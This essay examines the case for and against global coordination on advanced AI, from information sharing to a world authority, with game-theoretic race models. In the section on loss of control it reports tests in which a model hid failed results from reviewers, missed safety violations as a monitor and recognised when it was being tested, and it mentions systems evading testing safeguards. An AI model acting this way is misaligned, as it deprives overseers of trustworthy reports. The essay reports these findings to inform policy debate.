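# Should humanity coordinate globally to prepare for advanced AI? The case and the objections

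## What it would mean to prepare for advanced AI together

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds human experts across most intellectual work, including research on AI itself. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the leading systems, but the effects cross borders. Since the first international summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, governments, companies and researchers have argued over whether the world should prepare for such systems jointly. AsiaOne's *For the sake of humanity, please control the AI technology we created* (2026) reported that the heads of major AI companies went to the United Nations in September 2026 and asked it to regulate the technology they were designing. Joint preparation is generally called global coordination, which means any arrangement by which the states that matter for advanced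 AI adjust their conduct to one another, from sharing information to creating a common authority. Some people think it is indispensable, while others think it is impossible, unnecessary or dangerous.

As of December 2026, AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. According to the *Technical primer* published in November by the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, AI agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge the results. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) cites a report by Anthropic, a leading American developer, that in August AI completed 26% of its internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. If AI took over all of this work, it would build better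 AI with no human involved, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI today, but companies can copy software at will, so automation could add the equivalent of millions more. GovAI warns that this might squeeze years of progress into months and end in superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The fear is of self-improvement that humans do not control; Scribner (2026) points out in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* that self-improvement is not dangerous in itself. The AI Security Institute thinks progress could also slow down, but it told the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, that capabilities could outrun the ability to oversee them. It called this belief "highly uncertain" in a letter quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human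 control, calls for global action* (2026).

### What there is to prepare

Preparation involves much more than slowing down. Safety research comes first, since most other measures depend on it. The institute's letter to Burnham says that current safety techniques have serious limitations and that no reliable evidence shows they will suffice for much more capable systems. Testing before release comes next. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published in September with 21 other leaders, asks for mandatory tests and for independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. The leaders were responding to recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and broke into real-world systems. They also want governments to share reports of serious incidents so that countries can learn from one another's failures.

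Limits on development are the contested part, but they can stop short of a halt. GovAI lists a limit on how fast capabilities grow, safety conditions that a developer must meet before going further, and a rule that automated AI research take place on networks with no outside connection.

Countries can defend against misuse of AI even if no one accepts such limits. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the chemical weapons ban, could help countries assess AI-related threats in the same way as one another and share experts and emergency funds. The organisation has already hosted a workshop on AI and chemical safety. Cyberattacks are a more immediate threat. Burnham said that Britain saw more AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined.

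Preparing together would also mean sharing AI's gains and losses. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes training, infrastructure and controlled technology transfer for developing countries, modelled on existing programmes at the World Health Organization and the World Trade Organization. The losses include jobs, and GovAI wants emergency plans for disrupted labour markets. The rest of the preparation depends partly on this sharing, because a country that expects only danger from AI, or only restrictions from an agreement, has little reason to join.

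### Why each country might leave it to the others

Six households live on a dark lane. A street lamp would cost €600, and each household would value the light at €150. The light is worth €900 to them in total, so together they should buy the lamp. No household will buy it alone, though, and each would do best if the other five paid. If all six reason that way, the lane stays dark, and all six are worse off than if each had paid €100. In a collective action problem like this one, each party acts in its own interest and helps produce a result that all of them like less than one they could have reached together.

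A household that enjoys the light without paying for it is a free rider. If there is one free rider, the other five households pay €120 each and still come out ahead. With two, the remaining four pay €150 each and only break even. With three, the rest would have to pay €200 each, more than the light is worth to them, so the arrangement fails. The light is a public good because it reaches everyone on the lane, whether or not they pay, and one person's use of it leaves no less for others. A global public good has the same two properties worldwide.

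*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that if one state found a method for keeping AI systems under control and shared it, other states would probably adopt it. The paper cites a Cold War precedent, in which technology that hinders the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons was shared with the USSR. Holding back is harder than sharing knowledge. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes institutions that favour stronger safeguards but fear losing ground to others who move faster. When that fear leads developers or states to accept more risk than they otherwise would, they are in a race.

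The lamp comparison misleads in two ways. The lamp stays lit if one household refuses to pay, but a single state or company that stays outside an agreement might undo a limit on dangerous AI for everybody. The six households are also equals, while states and companies are not. *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, treats AI governance as a collective action problem and often speaks of what "we" should do. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026), a review of the book, replies that this "we" hides large differences in power. States control markets, infrastructure and strategic supplies, while a few companies decide what to build, how fast, and with what safeguards.

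### Six forms of coordination, from shallow to deep

Forms of coordination differ in depth, meaning how much freedom a state gives up and how much it must let others see. The order below is rough.

1. Exchange of information. Governments tell one another what they know and remain free to act as they please. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that rival powers swap the locations of their major AI data centres and updates on what their unreleased systems can do.

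2. Common standards. Countries agree on how developers should test models or report accidents, and each applies the standards at home. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, according to the Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), as Britain seeks a "Manchester Compact" on AI during its G20 presidency in 2027.

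3. Agreed prohibitions. States name things that none of them will do or allow, with or without a way of checking. Keeping AI out of nuclear command and control is one such "red line", and Chesterman sees signs that it is gaining support. Campaigners want more of them: AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement.

4. Verified limits or a halt. States cap development or stop it, and rely on verification, the methods by which parties check that the others are keeping the agreement. A common proposal is a training threshold, a limit on the compute (computing power, counted in arithmetic operations) that a developer may use to train one model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft.

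5. A joint international project. States pool money, computers and researchers and build advanced AI together. The usual model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund in common, hence the phrase "CERN for AI".

6. A world authority. One body makes rules for everyone and can permit or forbid the building of a system. Here the favourite model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) records many doubts about an "IAEA for AI", among them the speed of AI development and the large role of private companies. The real IAEA inspects and reports but leaves punishment to states and the UN Security Council, so an authority that could forbid things would go well beyond its model.

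The fifth form does not require the fourth, because a few states could run a joint project without limiting anybody else. The deeper forms also do not require the same law everywhere. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls only for countries to pay attention to the gaps between their rules.

The depth of coordination matters because most objections apply to some forms of coordination but not others. The fear of lock-in, where an institution, ruler or set of values becomes very hard to change, is a strong objection to a world authority that holds the most powerful AI, but it hardly applies to two governments that warn each other of accidents. Secret cheating could ruin an agreement to halt AI development, since the honest party stops while the cheat carries on. It does less harm to an agreement to share accident warnings, because a government that hides an accident mostly leaves the others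 knowing as little as they would have without the agreement, though they may feel safer than they should.

*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that global coordination is unrealistic for now if it means a shared view of the threats, uniform standards and binding enforcement. It still recommends starting with bilateral agreements and groups of willing laboratories, because even partial coordination makes it easier for the participants to predict one another's responses. Some partial coordination already exists. In June 2026, for example, Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on advanced AI safety, which the AI Security Institute published.

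Shallow forms of coordination have problems too, most obviously secrecy. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Rival governments will worry about this even more. Releasing details late or only to vetted people can partly address the problem, as can publishing indicators that reveal little sensitive information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three such indicators: how much of the research AI performs, how well people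 oversee its actions, and how the company divides its computing power.

An objection to a deep form of coordination can also apply to a shallow one that is meant as a first step toward it. *The Closing Window* recommends tracking AI chips, which it insists would not be a halt but would make one possible if governments ever judged it necessary. Someone who believes a halt would be a disaster has a reason to oppose the tracking too. The draft agreement on superintelligence likewise begins with secure communication channels between officials and reaches a formal treaty only at its fourth stage. So for each modest measure, it matters whether it is worth having for its own sake or only for what it leads to.

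### Three questions in one

"Should humanity coordinate?" combines three questions: whether coordination would be good, whether states could achieve it, and what form it should take. Whether it would be good depends on how large the risks are, what would be lost by delaying, and how far anyone can trust the people in charge. Whether states could achieve it depends on their incentives, on verification, and on the record of earlier agreements. The form it should take depends on the particular danger it is meant to address.

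People often answer one of these questions with an argument that belongs to another. "China would never agree" may be true, but it does not show that an agreement would be bad. Supporters make the opposite mistake at least as often, by showing that the world needs an institution and then assuming that someone will build it. Chesterman criticizes Maas for this, arguing that the reasons "we" need global governance do not explain why those with power would create it. He writes that when states discussed the matter at a UN summit in 2024, they did not want an ambitious new structure and had no money for one.

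The questions depend on one another. A halt might be good if every capable state observed it, but if only the careful ones did, the reckless ones might take the lead. Judging whether a halt would be good therefore requires judging who would observe it. Neither question can be settled without specifying the form of coordination. Someone can consistently want shared incident reports, think a verified halt desirable but out of reach, and dread a world authority because a catastrophe might make one achievable.

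One of the main camps, represented by the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) in Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human*, thinks that AI able to replace humans is not inevitable and that societies should prevent it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants to keep building AI but more slowly, so that safety work can keep up. Critics such as Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accept the case for regulation but don't trust the companies, including Anthropic, to set the pace. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reports that a group of mostly smaller and middle-sized powers wants international oversight, and that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a global "technology stability" body. Maas and others expect more from polycentric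 governance, rule by many overlapping and partly independent bodies, than from any single institution. Another camp puts staying ahead of rivals first; Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told the Journal that he hears this from the American president about China. Still others object mainly to delay, because AI may cure diseases that are killing people now.

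## The argument from shared risk

The most common argument for global coordination starts from danger. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, puts it bluntly: no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, building a technology that could overpower every government. Miotti heads ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban. Broken into steps, the argument is:

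1. Some failures of advanced AI would harm people everywhere, whoever built the system.
2. One careless developer could be enough to cause such a failure.
3. No state can protect itself alone.
4. So every state has a reason to act together with the others.

The argument from shared risk gives only a reason to act together. Other reasons, such as the hope of getting ahead, may outweigh it, and the argument does not show which form of coordination would help.

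### Could a failure of AI harm people everywhere?

Many failures of AI stay local. If a government's software wrongly cuts off people's benefits, that country's courts can deal with it. But AI could also help people launch cyberattacks and engineer diseases, which cross borders. Miotti worries most about loss of control, in which a system pursues its own aims and its developers cannot stop it. Unlike a nuclear weapon, whose owner decides whether to use it, a superintelligence that nobody controlled would leave the country that built it as exposed as any other.

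Some of the most recent official evidence on loss of control comes from Britain's AI Security Institute. Its directors wrote to the prime minister on 29 November 2026 (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*) that nobody knows how to ensure that a model "consistently acts as its developers intend", according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*. Faisal also reports that in the institute's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, hid failed results from reviewers. When the model reviewed transcripts itself, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it could also see the written chain of thought. It suspected that it was being tested in 85% of runs.

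These results matter because companies increasingly use AI to build and check other AI, though they don't show that a model is about to overthrow a government. The AI Security Institute notes in its primer that the more of this work AI does, the more each generation shapes the next. A checker that misses half of the violations could let faults pass from one model to its successor. A model that recognises a test may also behave better in it than elsewhere.

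The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described the same difficulty. Models were increasingly able to tell tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Ordinary safeguards were improving. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published a few months earlier, found that developers were layering them so that one could catch what another missed. Attackers who planted hidden instructions for a model to follow were succeeding less often, although sophisticated ones could still get through.

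AI is getting better at hacking. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, the doubling time had fallen below five months. Task length grows nearly threefold in a year at the slower rate and more than fivefold at the faster one. The strongest models since February have improved faster still.

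The institute's findings were less worrying a year ago. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, no model in the tests behind the institute's first trends report, in December 2025, showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour. The tests have changed as well as the models, so the contrast is not a measured trend. The later evidence shows that nobody can rule out a worldwide catastrophe by pointing to a safety method known to work on more capable systems, though it does not show that such a catastrophe is likely.

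### The view that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the strongest reasons to doubt that the risk is so large. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. Such technologies change the world, but slowly, because people have to build products and reorganise their work around them. They prefer building the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it (resilience) to keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands (nonproliferation).

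They defended this preference in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They accept that slow adoption is no protection against misuse, since attackers can use AI without waiting for organisations to adapt to it. But they argue that limiting who has AI would be hard to enforce. Nuclear nonproliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, whereas AI has no equivalent bottleneck and rivals can match the best systems within months. Governments that wanted to keep dangerous AI scarce would need increasingly strict controls, from licences for new models to limits on what researchers may publish, and a single discovery that made training cheaper could undo them all. Miotti disagrees that AI lacks a bottleneck and points to the handful of companies that make advanced chips.

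Resilience has a decent record in computer security. Programs called fuzzers feed software odd inputs until something breaks, and for years they have found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download them, but they became tools mainly for defenders, who had better access to the systems under test. Kapoor and Narayanan want the same approach for AI: rewards for people who report flaws, AI-assisted testing for hospitals and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic biology. They do not expect a smooth transition, and they concede that many public services are badly defended.

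Some of the replies accept half of this. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens thinks the pair are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, but that jobs are the wrong question. The 2026 essay was answering Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), which also agrees with them about jobs but argues that AI's abilities emerge in ways its developers do not foresee, so earlier technologies are a poor guide to its dangers. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* goes further and disputes six of the pair's theses, including the claims that AI progress has strict speed limits and that people can stay safe by controlling AI systems without giving them the right aims.

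In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, a joint statement with people who expect much faster change, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) agree that AI works mostly as a normal tool until a strong form of general intelligence arrives. The disagreement is mostly about what comes after that. Much therefore depends on whether AI can take over AI research. In a 2026 note on Anthropic's figures, Narayanan argues that handing tasks to AI is a long way from automating the whole process. Many companies now have AI write nearly all of their code, yet they still need engineers, and software has improved only moderately, if at all, for its users. Narayanan expects humans to keep doing the hard-to-specify work between tasks, and thinks this bottleneck helps them stay in control.

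But Narayanan makes an exception for full recursive self-improvement, which could break that control. He considers it arguably a much more important and feasible target for regulation than compute thresholds. So the best-known sceptic would regulate the same thing that worries the AI Security Institute.

Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, is more dismissive. He says that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, that enlarging today's language models will not be nearly enough, and that recursive self-improvement is an old science-fiction trope. The first point is less reassuring now that AI systems are also looking for the method. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that self-improvement without human involvement seemed to have come much closer in recent months (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

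Narayanan and Kapoor present their forecast as the median outcome and do not claim to be certain. The argument from shared risk therefore still largely holds, because people take precautions against fires that will probably never happen. Their better reply is that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be normal. This is a serious objection to the deeper forms of coordination. The two camps already agree on some modest measures, including transparency, audits and legal protection for safety research.

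### Is one careless developer enough?

The households' payments for the street lamp add up, so a generous household can make up for a mean one. Other public goods, which economists call weakest-link goods, depend on the smallest contribution instead of the total. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a round, low-lying island where each person owns a wedge of land and builds the sea wall along its edge. If nine walls are three metres high and the tenth is one metre, a two-metre flood comes over the tenth and floods the whole island. Scott Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), gives the eradication of smallpox as a real case, because as long as the virus was spreading in one country, travellers could carry it back to the others.

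If one uncontrolled AI system could harm the whole world, everyone's safety would depend largely on the least careful developer able to build such a system. Hirshleifer's example of an island protected by sea walls gives some reason for hope. The lowest wall determines how well the whole island is protected, so nobody can free-ride on a neighbour's high wall. Each islander therefore has a reason to match the others, and the rich have a reason to help the poor build. By the same logic, a country with good safety methods should share them freely.

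However, the comparison understates the temptation for AI developers to skimp on safety. An islander who builds a low wall saves some labour but is flooded along with everyone else, whereas a developer who skimps on safety may make money and gain a lead over competitors, which is how a race begins. A limit on dangerous AI fits better in Barrett's separate category of mutual restraint, which covers goods that consist in everyone refraining from something, because each party may be tempted to break the limit. Discovering a safety method is different again, since everybody could use the single best discovery. But as Miotti points out, even a brilliant solution would not stop another company or country from rushing ahead without it.

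Careful developers can cause the same result. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider a group whose members all want the common good, and any one of whom can take a step that affects everyone. Each member judges whether the step would do good, and is sometimes wrong. If they all act on their own judgement, the step happens whenever the most optimistic member approves of it, so it happens too often.

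Suppose that letting an AI system redesign itself unsupervised would be a mistake, and that each of *n* developers has a 5% chance of going ahead. If they judge independently, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.95^*n*, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95^*n*.

| Developers able to act | Chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 10 | 40% |
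| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

The number of capable developers therefore matters a great deal, and it tends to grow. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that rivals catch up within months. They mean this as an objection to restrictions, but it also supports the claim that one developer could be enough.

The figure of 40% for ten developers is correct only if their mistakes are independent. Leading developers read the same research and hire one another's staff, so they probably share many errors. If they always erred together, the chance of a mistake would stay at 5%, the same as for one developer. But the decision may come up repeatedly. Three developers who face it once a year for five years make fifteen decisions, and if those are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is 54%.

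Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should sometimes hold back even when their own judgement favours acting. They can discuss the matter first, or defer to a majority or a common authority. Even a weak rule, such as requiring two of the ten developers to approve before anyone went ahead, would cut the chance of a wrong decision from 40% to about 9%. Requiring everyone's consent, however, can block good projects. If each of ten governments could veto a safe and useful project, and each had a 5% chance of doing so by mistake, the world would lose the project 40% of the time.

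### Can a state protect itself alone?

A country can do a good deal to defend itself without other countries' agreement, and such defences work wherever an attack comes from. After the November cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions department, which investigators suspect AI tools enabled, the government promised a law requiring essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The budget had already added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

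Other defences depend on what other countries do. Screening orders for synthetic DNA does little good if the buyer can use a supplier abroad who does not check. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience needs many decision-makers to work together, and that the American government is not good at this even at home. So their alternative to nonproliferation also needs some coordination, though a shallower kind. Patched software and stocked hospitals would be little protection against a superintelligence that had escaped its developers. A powerful state could threaten to sabotage a foreign project before that happened, but it would have to find the project first, and it would risk a war.

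*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) makes the most general argument that separate states cannot protect themselves. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Nearly all so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and large factories, but nobody could have been sure of that before physicists did the research. Bostrom thinks civilisation might not have survived the discovery if a bomb had required only some glass, a piece of metal and a battery.

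Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably solve global coordination problems or stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns. People's motives also vary so much that somebody would use a destructive power if it were available. By devastation, Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

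He considers four remedies:

- restricting technological development;
- changing people's motives, so that few or none would want to cause destruction;
- very effective preventive policing;
- effective global governance.

Bostrom expects only limited help from restricting technology, since a general halt is hardly feasible, though slowing particular dangerous inventions may be worthwhile. Changing people's motives would not be enough either if the few who remained unchanged could still destroy everything. That leaves policing and global governance. In the extreme case, policing means watching almost everyone all the time, which Bostrom acknowledges carries a risk of tyranny.

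The right remedy for AI depends on who can build the dangerous systems. As long as building them takes enormous data centres, governments need to restrain only each other and a few companies. If small groups could build them, governments would have to watch far more people. Miotti expects the necessary resources to shrink, perhaps within a few years. If so, limiting a few companies now might prevent much more intrusive policing of everyone later. The urn is a thought experiment, though, not evidence that advanced AI is a black ball. An invention can also strengthen defenders, as the fuzzers did.

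### Different fears in Washington and Beijing

Governments act on the dangers they believe in. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. He was proposing the term as a new name for AI in general, not describing systems far beyond human ability. When AI is seen as a contest, the danger is losing to a rival. According to the news digest X-Risk Daily, American officials in May were increasingly concerned about advanced Chinese models, while Chinese state media highlighted the hacking abilities of Mythos, an American model made by Anthropic. China's premier, Li Qiang, had warned in 2025 that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies.

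Each side fears the other's AI, or being left without its own, rather than a danger they share. A government that fears coming second has a reason to hurry, and if it doubts that AI could escape human control, it will see little reason to slow down for the sake of the others. The argument from shared risk may therefore fail to persuade the two governments that matter most, even if it is sound.

They do not need to have the same fears, however, as long as one measure addresses both sides' fears. A channel for warning each other about AI-assisted attacks would do this, and the American officials said they wanted a channel of this kind. A halt would not address both sides' fears without proof that the rival had stopped too.

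*Keep the Coalition Large*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, offers the Cold War as a model. East and West each saw the other as a terrible threat, but they treated nuclear war as a different kind of threat, so they could set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. But both sides had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence escape. Both governments already recognise the danger of AI-assisted hacking, so they are more likely to reach a first agreement on that than on superintelligence.

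## Why competitors take risks they would rather avoid

Two governments or two companies can fear the same catastrophe and still rush the work that could cause it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. It said that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called this the classic prisoner's dilemma.

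Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In game theory, a prisoner's dilemma is a collective action problem in which each side does better by being selfish, whatever the other does. Whether an AI race has that structure depends largely on how dangerous the race is and how dangerous the racers think it is.

### A game between two states

In a simple model, two states each decide whether to race or to restrain themselves. If both restrain themselves, each gets 3 points. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, neither gains a lead and each gets 2. Whatever the other state does, each state gets 2 more points by racing (5 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 0). Both therefore race and get 2 points each, although they would each have had 3 if both had restrained themselves.

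Now suppose that racing can cause a catastrophe that costs each state 10 points, no matter who caused it. Its probability is *p* if one state races, *q* if both do, and zero if neither does. If either state races, both states' scores fall by the expected loss, 10*p* or 10*q*. Restraint is then the best answer to restraint if 3 ≥ 5 − 10*p*, or *p* ≥ 0.2. It is the best answer to racing if 0 − 10*p* ≥ 2 − 10*q*, or *q* − *p* ≥ 0.2, so the best choice for a state whose rival is already racing depends only on how much danger it would add by joining in.

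| *p* and *q* | Both restrain | Racing alone | Restraining alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.3 and 0.4 | 3 | 2 | −3 | −2 | Stag hunt |
| 0.3 and 0.6 | 3 | 2 | −3 | −4 | No dilemma |

With the lowest risks, racing is still better whatever the other state does, so both race and end up with 0 instead of 3. The middle row is a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each stays if he trusts the others and chases a hare if he doesn't. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, meaning that neither state gains by changing course alone. With these numbers, a state should show restraint if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. In the last row, restraint is better even against a rival that races, because joining in would double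 the risk from 30% to 60%.

In a fourth combination, such as *p* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.4, each state would like to race alone but would back down if the other had clearly committed to racing. Game theorists call this chicken, and it rewards whoever commits first.

The prizes are the same in every row, so the states' beliefs about risk determine which game they are playing. If both believe the figures in the first row but those in the last row are true, they will race and face a 60% chance of catastrophe. The states may also disagree about the risk, and one sceptical government is enough to start a race. A state that believes the first row will race whatever its rival does. A rival that believes the middle row would have held back if the first state did, but will now race too.

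The threshold of 0.2 is the 2 points gained by racing divided by the 10 points lost in a catastrophe. If a catastrophe meant losing 100 points, the threshold would fall to 0.02. People who expect AI to kill everyone if it goes wrong should therefore find racing irrational even at small risks. An agreement can also change the payoffs directly, as some environmental treaties have done. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a penalty of just over 1 point for racing when the other side does not would turn the game into a stag hunt.

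*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that it is a stag hunt, which the paper calls a trust dilemma. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that adding existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. If Katzke and Futerman are right, inspectors have an easier job, because they mainly have to reassure states that already want to comply.

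### The most influential model of an AI race

States and companies decide not only whether to race but also how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice of how careful to be for any number of teams.

Each team has a random ability between 0 and μ and picks a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, its ability minus its safety, builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. It therefore values a rival's success as much as its own when enmity is 0, and considers it as bad as a disaster when enmity is 1.

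A team that shaves a little off its safety becomes a little more likely to win, but it also makes disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. If nobody knows anyone's ability, including their own, these effects balance when every team chooses

*s* = μ / (*en*),

where *n* is the number of teams, or complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also solved the model for teams that know only their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2, so that ability can vary twice as much as safety:

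| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any ability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In this model, more teams make the race more dangerous, and less enmity makes it safer. Surprisingly, knowledge also makes it more dangerous. When every team knows the others' abilities, the strongest team always wins, but its lead limits how careful it can be. If it were too careful, the second team would find it worthwhile to take more risk and overtake it. The leader's safety level can therefore be no higher than its lead divided by the level of enmity, *e*. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, that means an 80% chance of disaster.

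These effects have exceptions. If each team knows only its own ability, only weak teams take risks, and the winner of a large field is rarely weak, so adding teams can lower the overall risk. At μ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, it falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. Full knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge when both ability and enmity matter little.

The model's most pessimistic feature is its assumption that no team can stop, so somebody always builds the AI. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could merge, share discoveries or agree to move away from the equilibrium, but they don't model an agreement. Each team also chooses its safety level only once and can't respond to what the others do. Finally, the model assumes that a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival, which is strange if the disaster might kill everyone and makes taking risks look more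 attractive than it should.

### Models with more ways out

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. In their model, two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose to pause or race. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and losing control of a superintelligence can do more harm than winning does good. If the harm is great enough, both pause. If it is small and the two are almost level, both race. In between, the game can be a stag hunt, in which each state prefers to pause only if the other does too. In another case, the frontrunner pauses because it has a good chance of winning anyway, while the laggard races to overtake it.

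A smaller prize for winning leaves more room for a pause. So does moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, because neither state can count on a sprint to succeed. Roussel and colleagues admit that this room currently appears limited, but they expect it to grow as fear of AI spreads. The fears that matter in their model are those of the two governments, yet much of their evidence is open letters and opinion polls, such as a 2023 poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction.

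In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change how fast they develop a technology at any time, while safety research advances steadily. Once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and the risk may grow as the gap widens. If the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they mainly study, in which firms respond to the current situation. If it is moderate, the firms may either race or pace themselves. If it is high, pacing is the only such equilibrium, and the leader stops at a chosen distance ahead of safety research and waits until the research or its rival catches up.

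These firms care only about profit, yet they can pace themselves without a government making them slow down, which is more encouraging than anything in the 2013 model. But they do so only if the danger is high enough and they know that it is. Faster safety research favours pacing, though in a simple version of the model, even research that advances almost as fast as AI does not rule out a race.

Secrecy has the opposite effect here from the one in *Racing to the Precipice*. If firms can hide new abilities until release, pacing becomes harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The two results are compatible because teams that choose only once can't use information to hold each other back, as firms that watch each other can. AI companies repeatedly decide how fast to move, so Fudenberg and Koh's setting seems more realistic. Openness still has a drawback,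 since a laggard can see how close it is to the front.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers how much competition speeds up three laboratories during the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they get through it in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on the share of computing power that goes to research would extend the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%.

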